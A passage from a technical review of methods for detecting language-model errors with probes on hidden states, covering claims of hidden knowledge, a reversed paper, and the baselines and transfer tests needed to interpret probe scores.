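*K* is essentially the AUROC for a single question, so recognising hard questions does not raise it. They compute *K* once with scores based on the model's output probabilities and once with a probe on its hidden states. If the probe gives a clearly higher *K* than every output-based score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

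Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and there are five candidates, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | no | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Canberra | yes | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Canberra, ACT | yes | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Perth | no | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. Output probability ranks "Canberra" above "Melbourne" and "Perth", and "Canberra, ACT" above only "Perth", so *K* is 3/6, or 0.50. The probe score ranks "Canberra" above all three wrong answers and "Canberra, ACT" above two, so *K* is 5/6, or 0.83. The probe's *K* is higher by 33 percentage points, or 67% in relative terms.

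Gekhman and colleagues applied this to about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had a language model judge which were correct. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so they added it. Their probe was a linear classifier on the hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. They compared it with the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

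The probe gave the highest *K* for all three models and all four types of question. Its relative lead over the best output-based score averaged 40% but varied widely, from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the lead was 12.5%, based on 200 samples per question.

The training and test questions had no people, products or companies in common, so the probe could not just have memorised the answers. But it was trained on labelled examples and the three output-based scores were not, which may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the output-based scores using the same labels. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) has a similar imbalance. A linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text output, but the known values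 may also have corrected errors of scale in the model's estimates.

### Answers the model never gives

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not generated it in any sample.

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe gave "Volvo Buses" the highest score, 0.465, and every other candidate 0.08 or less. An error detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have rejected every candidate, including the correct one.

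The 9%, about one in six of the questions with no correct sample, is unlikely to be luck. Random ranking would put the reference answer first that often if there were only five wrong candidates, and 1,000 samples probably produce many more. The probe may instead give higher scores to well-formed names, because the right answers in its training data came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from high-temperature sampling, which produces more odd answers. Adding an equally well-formed but wrong name to each list of candidates, such as the reference answer to another question, would test this.

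Gekhman and colleagues gained only a little accuracy by using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples. The probe's choices averaged 23.7% accuracy, a 12% relative improvement over greedy decoding (21.2%), while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the model had generated one would have given 44.3%, so the probe succeeded on only about half of those questions. Adding the reference answers to the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

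### A similar claim that did not hold up

In October 2026, Armstrong and colleagues reported much larger gains in "Correctness Is a Direction". On science questions, they raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 48% to 80% by choosing the option that scored highest along their averaged direction, which was computed from fifty examples. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gains were 38 to 52 points across five models.

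The current version of the paper is now titled "Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not" and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The direction is less accurate than the best answer the model gives by letter in all 36 comparisons on knowledge questions, with TruthfulQA as an exception. The paper's listing still calls it version 1 and gives no date or reason for the revision, so a citation may refer to either text.

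The result probably reversed because the revised paper used a stronger baseline. The original paper used cloze scoring, which attaches each option to the question separately and chooses the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The model can't compare the options, and an option can score badly just because its wording is unusual. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the options and the model answers with a letter. The direction still beats cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 comparisons in the revised paper, but this no longer supports the inference that the model's hidden states contain knowledge missing from its output.

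Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, help explain why it matters to show a model the options together. In two models, a probe could decode the chosen option soon after the last option in the list, but could decode its letter only later, close to the answer. When they shuffled the letters, the early signal still identified the position of the chosen option. The models therefore seem to choose an option before selecting its letter. Cloze scoring doesn't show the options together, so a model can't compare them.

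A separate study, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), supports the revised conclusion. It tested whether adding hidden states to the model's scores for all the options helps a detector predict if the model's choice is correct. Hidden states clearly helped in only two of eight comparisons, both on yes-or-no questions. The other six were inconclusive.

Problems were already visible in the original paper. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among five generated answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% for greedy decoding, although a perfect chooser would have reached 46.7%. They attributed this to the different format of the generated answers. They also reported that the correct option outscored all three alternatives on 69.3% of science questions, but that figure is the AUROC of 0.693, calculated from individual answers pooled across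 questions. The same model picked the right option only 61.1% of the time.

The TruthfulQA result may also partly reflect cautious wording rather than truth. The original paper noted that overconfident answers on this test are systematically wrong, so a direction fitted to fifty of its questions could favour cautious answers. The revision matters less for the paper's comparisons of layers and of ways to compute the direction, because none of them depends on how well the model itself answers.

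Gekhman and colleagues' result is more robust in one respect, because they compare against P(True). This baseline lets the model check each candidate and is stronger than the probability of the answer, but it still presents only one candidate at a time. It is an open question whether the gap they found would remain if the model could compare the candidates directly.

### Why a decodable answer may not come out

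Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, offer an explanation for why a model sometimes gives another answer when the right one is decodable. They tested each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions and studied only the first token of the answer. They called a failure "readable" if, across the middle layers, the right token scored higher than the decoys, which were up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other birthplaces.

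Ruscio and Thompson could read the correct answer from the hidden states in 27% to 31% of failures using a trained probe. A control probe, trained with a random candidate marked as correct, gave 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine candidates. The logit lens and a version of it corrected for differences between layers each gave a similar or larger share than the trained probe, but all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. Whether a particular answer counts as readable therefore depends heavily on the method.

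Their explanation is that the right token gets too little support in the final hidden state. The model's score for a token *v* is

$$z_v = (h \cdot u_v)\,\lVert W_v \rVert$$

where *h* is the final hidden state after normalisation, $W_v$ is the token's vector in the unembedding, $\lVert W_v \rVert$ is the length of that vector and $u_v$ is its direction. The length is fixed for each token, so the product $h \cdot u_v$, which they call the support, determines how the score changes between questions. The model picks the right token only if its score is higher than that of its strongest rival.

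To test this, they raised the right token's support to its median level in the model's successful answers. Suppose the right token scores 14 and its rival 16, the two tokens' vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Raising the right token's score to 18 also raises the rival's by 0.3 × 4, to 17.2, so the right token now scores higher. If the rival had started at 17.5, it would have ended at 18.7 and still scored higher than the right token.

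The change made the model pick the right first token in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for equally large changes in random directions. In five models from the newer Qwen3 family, it worked in 47% of failures for the smallest model and 85% for the largest.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the edit uses the correct answer. Raising any token's support far enough will make the model pick it, even if the model has no information that the token is correct. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge that the edit shows only that more support would be enough to fix the error, not what caused it.

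A decodable answer is not necessarily one that the model almost gave. Near misses should be easier to repair, but when Ruscio and Thompson paired readable failures with unreadable ones that had lost by a similar margin, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The difference was statistically clear in five of the models.

Common words have a built-in advantage in the final scores, but this seems to explain few of the failures, since removing the direction associated with word frequency recovered the right token in only 2% to 5% of them. The wording of the prompt seems to matter more. For some questions, the model succeeded with one prompt format and failed with another. Copying the hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, recovered the right token in 56% to 89% of cases.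 Copying it from a different question did so in at most 12%. The support for the right token is therefore largely in place before the last quarter of the network, although this doesn't explain why one format produces it and another doesn't.

A low probability for the first token could also explain why some answers never appeared in Gekhman and colleagues' samples. If the first token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, even if the model would always complete the answer correctly from there.

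Common software returns a model's last hidden state already normalised. The code for an earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study normalised it again, a mistake that anyone probing the final layer could make. The resulting scores gave the same top token as the model in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. The earlier version claimed that raising the right token's support almost never worked in Qwen 2.5 3B. In the corrected study, which also used different prompts, it worked in 91% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson also withdrew their claim that models fall into two types.

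Applying the edit during generation corrected the first token in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer in only 31% to 38%. Many names begin with the same token, and the edit does not guide the model after the first token.

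## Checking what hidden states add to the visible text

The hidden state after a question contains a lot of information about the question itself, such as its topic, its format and how well known its subject is. If these features predict errors, a probe can score well without detecting anything about how the model is handling that particular question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three such shortcuts in common sets of factual questions. A model may know science better than history, so the topic can predict errors. The format can also predict them, because a question with two options is easier to guess correctly than an open one. Incomplete answer keys also create apparent errors that depend on the topic. For example, if the key gives only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, an answer that correctly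 names another of his fields counts as wrong.

The wording of the answers can also reveal which ones are false. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that four of six test sets for detecting made-up answers put a correct and a false answer into the same prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based only on the words of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe could do similarly well there without detecting anything about the model. On HaluBench, which doesn't have this flaw, the word score was no better than guessing, while the best probes still reached about 0.91. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

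Researchers check for such shortcuts in three main ways: with random labels, with predictors that use only the text and the output probabilities, and with probes on another model's hidden states. Random labels rule out the least, and probes on another model's hidden states rule out the most.

### Random labels

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it on held-out examples whose labels are also shuffled. If the probe still beats guessing, something is wrong with the data or the scoring. This happened in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, where some probes had to pick the best of several candidate answers. Guessing would succeed 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, and the study found no explanation. One early-layer probe trained on real labels reached 40%, which is 12 points above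 guessing but only 6 points above the same probe trained on shuffled labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed random labels that a probe can learn, but only by memorising them. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs. ELMo has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two accuracies:

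$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large MLP can memorise a random table almost as well as it predicts real parts of speech, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about how ELMo represents them. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but much more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

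Researchers could run a similar control on the probes for the correct hundreds digit of a sum. Three-digit numbers that add up to less than 1,000 have 36 possible pairs of hundreds digits, and researchers could assign a random digit to each pair. Sun and colleagues' 560 training sums contain about 15 examples per pair on average. If a late-layer probe learned the random digits as easily as the true ones, it might be combining the two numbers itself. Their control at layer 5 does not rule this out.

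Some researchers question what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task is nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task's random tags. Its method uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on the control task, which made it seem unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which depends less on the probe's settings.

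More basically, random labels cannot show whether a probe detects errors or only recognises hard questions. Shuffling breaks the link between errors and difficulty as well as the link between errors and the hidden states, so a probe that relies only on difficulty also fails on shuffled labels and passes the check.

Shuffling labels within groups tests whether a probe detects more than which group a state belongs to. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The control probe can still use position, so any advantage over it must come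 from something else. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same method can control for difficulty. In the earlier example of easy, medium and hard programming tasks, the difficulty levels alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.82. If the labels are shuffled within each level, a control probe can still reach that figure by recognising the level. A real probe with an AUROC of 0.88 would beat a control with fully shuffled labels by 0.38, but would beat this one by only 0.06. The method works only for sources of difficulty that the researcher knows about and can label.

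### What the question alone predicts

Seo and colleagues tested how well the text of a question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer it correctly. They encoded each question with sBERT, a text encoder whose 22.7 million parameters are too few to store many facts, and trained a classifier on the encodings. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on Llama's own hidden states. On five other sets, the text classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.70.

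When the training and test questions from ParaRel shared no topics, the text classifier fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. The probability Llama assigned to its answer when asked to reply in one word scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.73. Much of the probe's original score therefore came from learning which topics Llama is bad at. A probe that has learned this can be useful to someone whose questions stay within those topics, but its score isn't evidence that the model represents whether it knows a particular answer.

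Another way to test whether probes rely on telltale wording is to write cases in which the wording misleads. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for, rather than whether an answer is wrong. On 220 misleading requests, the accuracy of probes on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94% to 60%, while the accuracy of three text classifiers fell from 83–86% to 36–39%. The probes evidently relied on wording too, but less than the classifiers did.

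### Five blocks of information outside the hidden states

A detector used after the model has answered should also be compared with what the answer and its probabilities reveal. Li, Ma and Wang built a particularly thorough baseline of this kind for *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. It has five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, such as the chosen letter
- its surface form, including length and format
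- the text of the answer
- signals from generation, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples
- the prompt

A separate logistic regression turns each of the five blocks into a score, and another combines the scores. Li and colleagues then add a sixth score from the hidden states and keep everything else the same. The resulting rise in AUROC is the conditional gain.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue number. An answer counts as wrong if it contains a number that doesn't exist in the catalogue. The other task is multiple choice.

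| Task and model | Five blocks | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, with its full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

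All five gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The hidden states alone detect errors much better in the recall task, but they add far less there because the baseline is already almost perfect. One reason is that the same catalogue numbers can appear in both training and test data. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gives an AUROC of 0.983. A user could also look the number up.

The small gains on recall make the hidden states look less informative than they may be, because an AUROC close to 1 leaves little room for improvement. One can estimate how good an independent signal would have to be to produce each gain. If all scores follow normal distributions of equal width, the answer is

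$$z_{\text{extra}} = \sqrt{z_{\text{after}}^2 - z_{\text{before}}^2}$$

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to an AUROC, such as 1 for 0.84 and 2 for 0.98. For Qwen, the gain of 0.0016 on recall would take an independent signal with an AUROC of 0.70, and the gain of 0.0289 on multiple choice one with an AUROC of 0.68. All five rows of the table give values between 0.68 and 0.71. On this rough estimate, the hidden states contribute about equally to both tasks, and the gains differ mainly because the baselines do.

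The same estimate changes the interpretation of one of Seo and colleagues' results. The probe's lead over the text classifier grew from 6 points to 13 when the topics were new, which they take as a sign that information about the model itself played a larger role. But the larger gain requires a weaker independent signal. Rising from 0.58 to 0.70 on new topics takes a signal of 0.69, compared with 0.78 for rising from 0.83 to 0.89 on familiar ones.

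Conditional gains also depend on how complete the baseline is. Llama usually explained its choice, and its gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 once the baseline included the full response. Qwen usually gave just a letter, so including its response made little difference. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from both detectors, the gain grew but the combined detector became less accurate. A large gain can therefore reflect a weak baseline, and is hard to interpret without the baseline's AUROC.

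*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether misleading shortcuts in physics problems will affect a model's answers. The probe's advantage depended heavily on the baseline. It beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11, but a predictor based on the uncertainty of the model's output by only 0.033, too little to distinguish from chance with 135 groups of problems. Adding hidden states to a combination of other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for this gain just includes zero.

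### Predicting success before an answer appears

Li and colleagues' text classifiers all use frequencies of words and short strings of characters, so they may miss clues that a language model would find in the same text. Kirin tested stronger text classifiers in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A looped model passes each token through the same stack of layers several times. The study used Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. Given a few facts and rules, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

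An earlier version of the test used all the text before the line that gives the final answer. In 56% of answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been detecting a finished answer. Kirin therefore generated new answers and used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding answers that already contained a conclusion by that point. The new test covered 412 answers, 45 of them wrong.

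| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Surface features (probabilities of the 48 tokens) | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, given the text | 0.552 |
| Word frequencies in the question and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, given the text | 0.770 |

The probe's AUROC is much higher than that of the token probabilities, but only 0.07 higher than that of a predictor using two simple facts about the question. DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the same text, scores 0.012 higher than the probe. That difference is well within the margin of error, so neither is clearly better. DeBERTa's result also depends heavily on how responses are labelled. Some responses give more than one final answer, and when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead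 of its last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

A second set of 1,164 harder questions gives firmer evidence that the text contains much of the same information. The probe distinguished a right answer from a wrong one to the same question 74% of the time, which suggests that it detects more than difficulty. A word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens succeeded 75% of the time, and DeBERTa 72%, so the first words of the reasoning apparently differ between right and wrong answers. A probe may still be more convenient, because it is a linear classifier on vectors the model computes anyway.

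The study also describes a mistake that can distort measurements of conditional gain. Earlier versions combined 24,576 numbers from the hidden states with a few surface features and compressed them all together with principal component analysis. The surface features received almost no weight, so the combined detector was effectively just the probe. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the surface features fixes this.

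### Another model's hidden states

Simple text classifiers are bad at estimating how obscure a fact is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best of four prompt-based predictors by 21 to 25 percentage points on two sets of trivia questions. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that Llama's hidden states reveal which facts it has learned, because the predictors used only word frequencies and simple features of the question. These can't show whether a name is famous unless it appears in the questions the predictors were trained on. Another language model is a much stricter baseline because it has learned many of the same names from its own training data.

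In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to predict whether a model would answer exam questions correctly. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets 78.3% of these questions right, so always predicting success would do about as well, and the tie is weaker evidence than it seems. The test that included Llama's answers is more informative, and there Qwen judged them better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knows more of the right answers.

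In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with probes. They used the 7- to 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. To predict whether Llama would answer questions correctly, for example, they trained one linear probe on Llama's hidden states and others on Qwen's and Gemma's hidden states for the same questions. All probes used the hidden state at the last token of the question. Three of the datasets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics.

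On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its success better than other models' hidden states did. Gemma's states were slightly better than the other models' at predicting its own success on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of Qwen's and Llama's success. Gemma's states may simply contain more information about how hard a question is.

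Despite these results, hidden states could still contain information specific to their own model, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma's hidden states predict whether Gemma will succeed, they also predict fairly well whether Llama will. Ashuach and colleagues call this the agreement confound. To remove it, they trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those that exactly one of the two models got right.

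On these disagreements, a model's own hidden states were better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. In mathematics they had no advantage. The factual advantage is usually given as about 5%, but that is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

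In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as a possible outside source, probes on a model's own hidden states beat probes on another model's states by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC for the original three models. For Gemma on trivia questions, the difference was 0.034, or 6.8% of the AUROC from the other model's states, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for those states and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The same calculation for the other combinations gives 0.50 to 0.57 for a model's own states, so even a probe with access to the right model is barely better than guessing on these questions. These figures are averages over layers, including early ones where a model's own states had no advantage. At the best layers, the difference reached 0.08.

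Part of the advantage may arise because the disagreements mislead the other probe. Suppose Gemma's hidden states reveal whether Gemma will succeed. A probe trained to predict Llama's success from them learns to treat Gemma's success as a good sign for Llama. On the disagreements, only one model succeeds, so this signal pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. The gap is still evidence that some hidden states contain information specific to their model, but it overstates how much that information helps to predict the model's own errors.

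Much of what the probes detect seems to be familiarity with the subject. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that only listed its names and nouns, then trained new probes to predict success on the original question. On factual questions, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. This fits the argument in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge about the subject. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, the new probes were no better than guessing, because a list of nouns doesn't specify what to calculate.

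### Why arithmetic detectors can still succeed

Ashuach and colleagues' probes showed no advantage in mathematics, whereas Sun and colleagues' detectors predicted errors in short sums with more than 90% accuracy. The probes' position explains much of the difference. Ashuach and colleagues' problems call for long solutions, and the models could write up to 2,048 tokens after the question. At the last token of the question, a model has not yet worked through the steps where it might make a mistake. In a prompt such as "327+471=", the model writes the first digit of the result from the last token, so most of the relevant computation takes place there.

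Timing could also explain part of the contrast between mathematics and factual knowledge. The models had at most 32 tokens to answer a factual question, so recall was probably under way by the end of the question. Ashuach and colleagues prefer the explanation that the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure and is equally visible to any model. Repeating the comparison at the token where the model writes its result could separate the two explanations.

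Other studies also suggest that the probe's position matters. Orgad and colleagues' probes for mathematics problems did much better at the exact answer token than at the end of the question. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene or hold back did only modestly better than a word-frequency classifier before the model had reasoned, but substantially better afterwards.

At a later position, other predictors also have more information. Once the model has written 898 after "327+471=", any program that can add will find the error from the text alone. For a sum, hidden states can add something only before the model writes the digit, when it isn't yet known whether this particular model will make a mistake. Sun and colleagues' balanced test doesn't show whether their detectors predict this model's mistakes or just recognise sums with difficult carries.

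The study used two models, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3, so a natural next step would be to train a probe on Phi-3's hidden states at the equals sign to predict Gemma's errors. This probe could then be compared with one trained on Gemma's own hidden states, using sums that only one of the models gets wrong. If both probes did equally well, the detectors would probably be measuring the difficulty of the sum.

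## Testing a probe on tasks and errors it was not trained on

Held-out test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a probe will work on other kinds of data. In practice, a probe trained on bare sums may be used on word problems, and one trained on trivia will eventually be used on a question about medicine.

To test transfer, a researcher keeps the probe's weights, layer and threshold fixed, applies the probe to the new data, and compares its score with that of a probe trained on the new data. Without this comparison, a low score could mean that errors in the new task are hard for any probe to detect.

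Sun and colleagues successfully trained new probes for subtraction, larger numbers and Phi-3. Their method therefore works in several settings, but this doesn't test whether a probe trained in one setting works in another. A probe trained on three-digit additions might still fail on subtractions, and it could not run on Phi-3 because Phi-3's hidden states differ in length from those of the model it was trained on.

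### From bare sums to word problems

Sun and colleagues tested whether detectors trained only on bare sums also work on word problems. They took addition-only problems from GSM8K, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had Gemma 2 2B write each step of its solution as an equation. From each solution they took the first wrong step, or the first step if all were right, for a total of 685 steps. The detectors reached about 85% accuracy on these steps, as good as most detectors trained on the steps themselves (80% to 90%).

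The new task is more similar to the old one than it seems. Gemma wrote the bare sums in the same bracketed equation format, and the probe's input was again the hidden state at the equals sign. The text just before that token was therefore much the same in both settings, and only the surrounding story was new.

The best detector, the single MLP at layer 25, also missed wrong steps much more often than it flagged right ones. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. If half of the 685 steps were wrong, it caught 52% of the errors and its accuracy was 73%. Its accuracy would be 85% only if 38% of the steps were wrong, in which case it caught 69% of the errors. In ordinary use, about 6% of Gemma's correctly formatted steps are wrong. At that rate, between a third and a half of the steps the detector flagged would be wrong.

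Transfer was much weaker when Gemma could write its reasoning freely, as a list of steps mixing words and numbers. The probes had been trained on bare sums with three to five digits. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the numbers and the result from each step, and the probes took as input the hidden state just before the first digit of the result. In the last column below, a detector flags an error when the two digit probes disagree.

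| Type of probe | Model output | Ground truth | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 85.5% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Logistic | 87.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| Circular | 66.3% | 49.3% | 61.3% |

The single MLP was again the best detector, but it was only 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. All the probe accuracies are slightly too high, because each comes from the layer that did best on the test data. The looser format may not explain the whole drop, since the training sums also differed from those in the first test.

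The MLP and logistic probes still predicted the model's output fairly well, so most of the drop in accuracy was in predicting the correct answer. About half of the steps were wrong, so by the earlier bound, 69% accuracy guarantees only 38% accuracy on the wrong steps, compared with 80% on bare sums. The bound gives no guarantee for the circular probe. There is therefore little evidence that a probe trained on bare sums would make the right corrections in free-form reasoning.

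### Longer calculations

Probes also transfer less well to equations with more operations than those they were trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a given equation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", is correct. The researchers supplied the equations, so these probes test whether a statement is true, not whether the model itself made a mistake. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on equations with one operation did well on similar equations, worse on those with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three.

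Transfer was poor partly because right and wrong cases were harder for any linear probe to separate in three-operation equations. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on these equations had an AUROC of only 0.59.

The one-operation probe did much better on simple statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", where its average AUROC was 0.96. Difficulty therefore seems to have mattered more than subject here, although the harder equations were also longer, which could have contributed to the drop.

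### From one skill to another

Orgad and colleagues found that their error detectors transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, but lost most of their lead over token scores on tasks that require a different skill. They concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation of how well probes transfer between tasks. They trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets to predict whether an answer from Qwen 2.5 7B was right. The datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics datasets.

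They then compared the directions of the probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for the two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and each transferred well to the other's set. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

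A probe fails on a new task if the direction that separates correct from wrong answers there is perpendicular to the one it learned. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions. For trivia questions, correct answers lie one step to the right of the centre and wrong answers one step to the left. For word problems, correct answers lie one step above the centre and wrong answers one step below. A probe trained on trivia scores points by how far to the right they lie. It gives no weight to the vertical direction, so all word-problem answers get the same score, even though that direction separates correct from wrong answers perfectly.

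Between these extremes, the old probe keeps part of the separation. If scores are normally distributed and the noise is equal in all directions, then

$$z_{\text{transfer}} = z_{\text{own}} \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two directions and *z* is again the number of standard deviations that corresponds to an AUROC. Suppose a probe trained on the new task has an AUROC of 0.95. The transferred probe would then have an AUROC of 0.88 at a cosine of 0.7, 0.79 at 0.5, 0.69 at 0.3 and 0.50 at 0.

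A negative cosine is worse than a cosine of zero, because the probe then ranks wrong answers above right ones. Poulis and colleagues found an extreme case in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on those statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The failure disappeared in the middle layers. A probe's score on its own task therefore can't show which layer is best for transfer.

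A probe's threshold can fail on a new task even when its direction still separates correct answers from wrong ones. If all the word problems in the sketch lay ten steps further to the right, a trivia probe would classify every answer to them as correct. Azizian and colleagues found that hidden states form separate clusters for most tasks, and they suggest this is a likely reason the probes transferred poorly. A shift that is the same for all answers in a task may explain why false-positive rates varied so much, but it can't explain a low AUROC within that task, because it doesn't change how the probe ranks the answers.

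Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers (false positives) on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method of setting the threshold, designed for several tasks, reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

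### Why a low cosine can mislead

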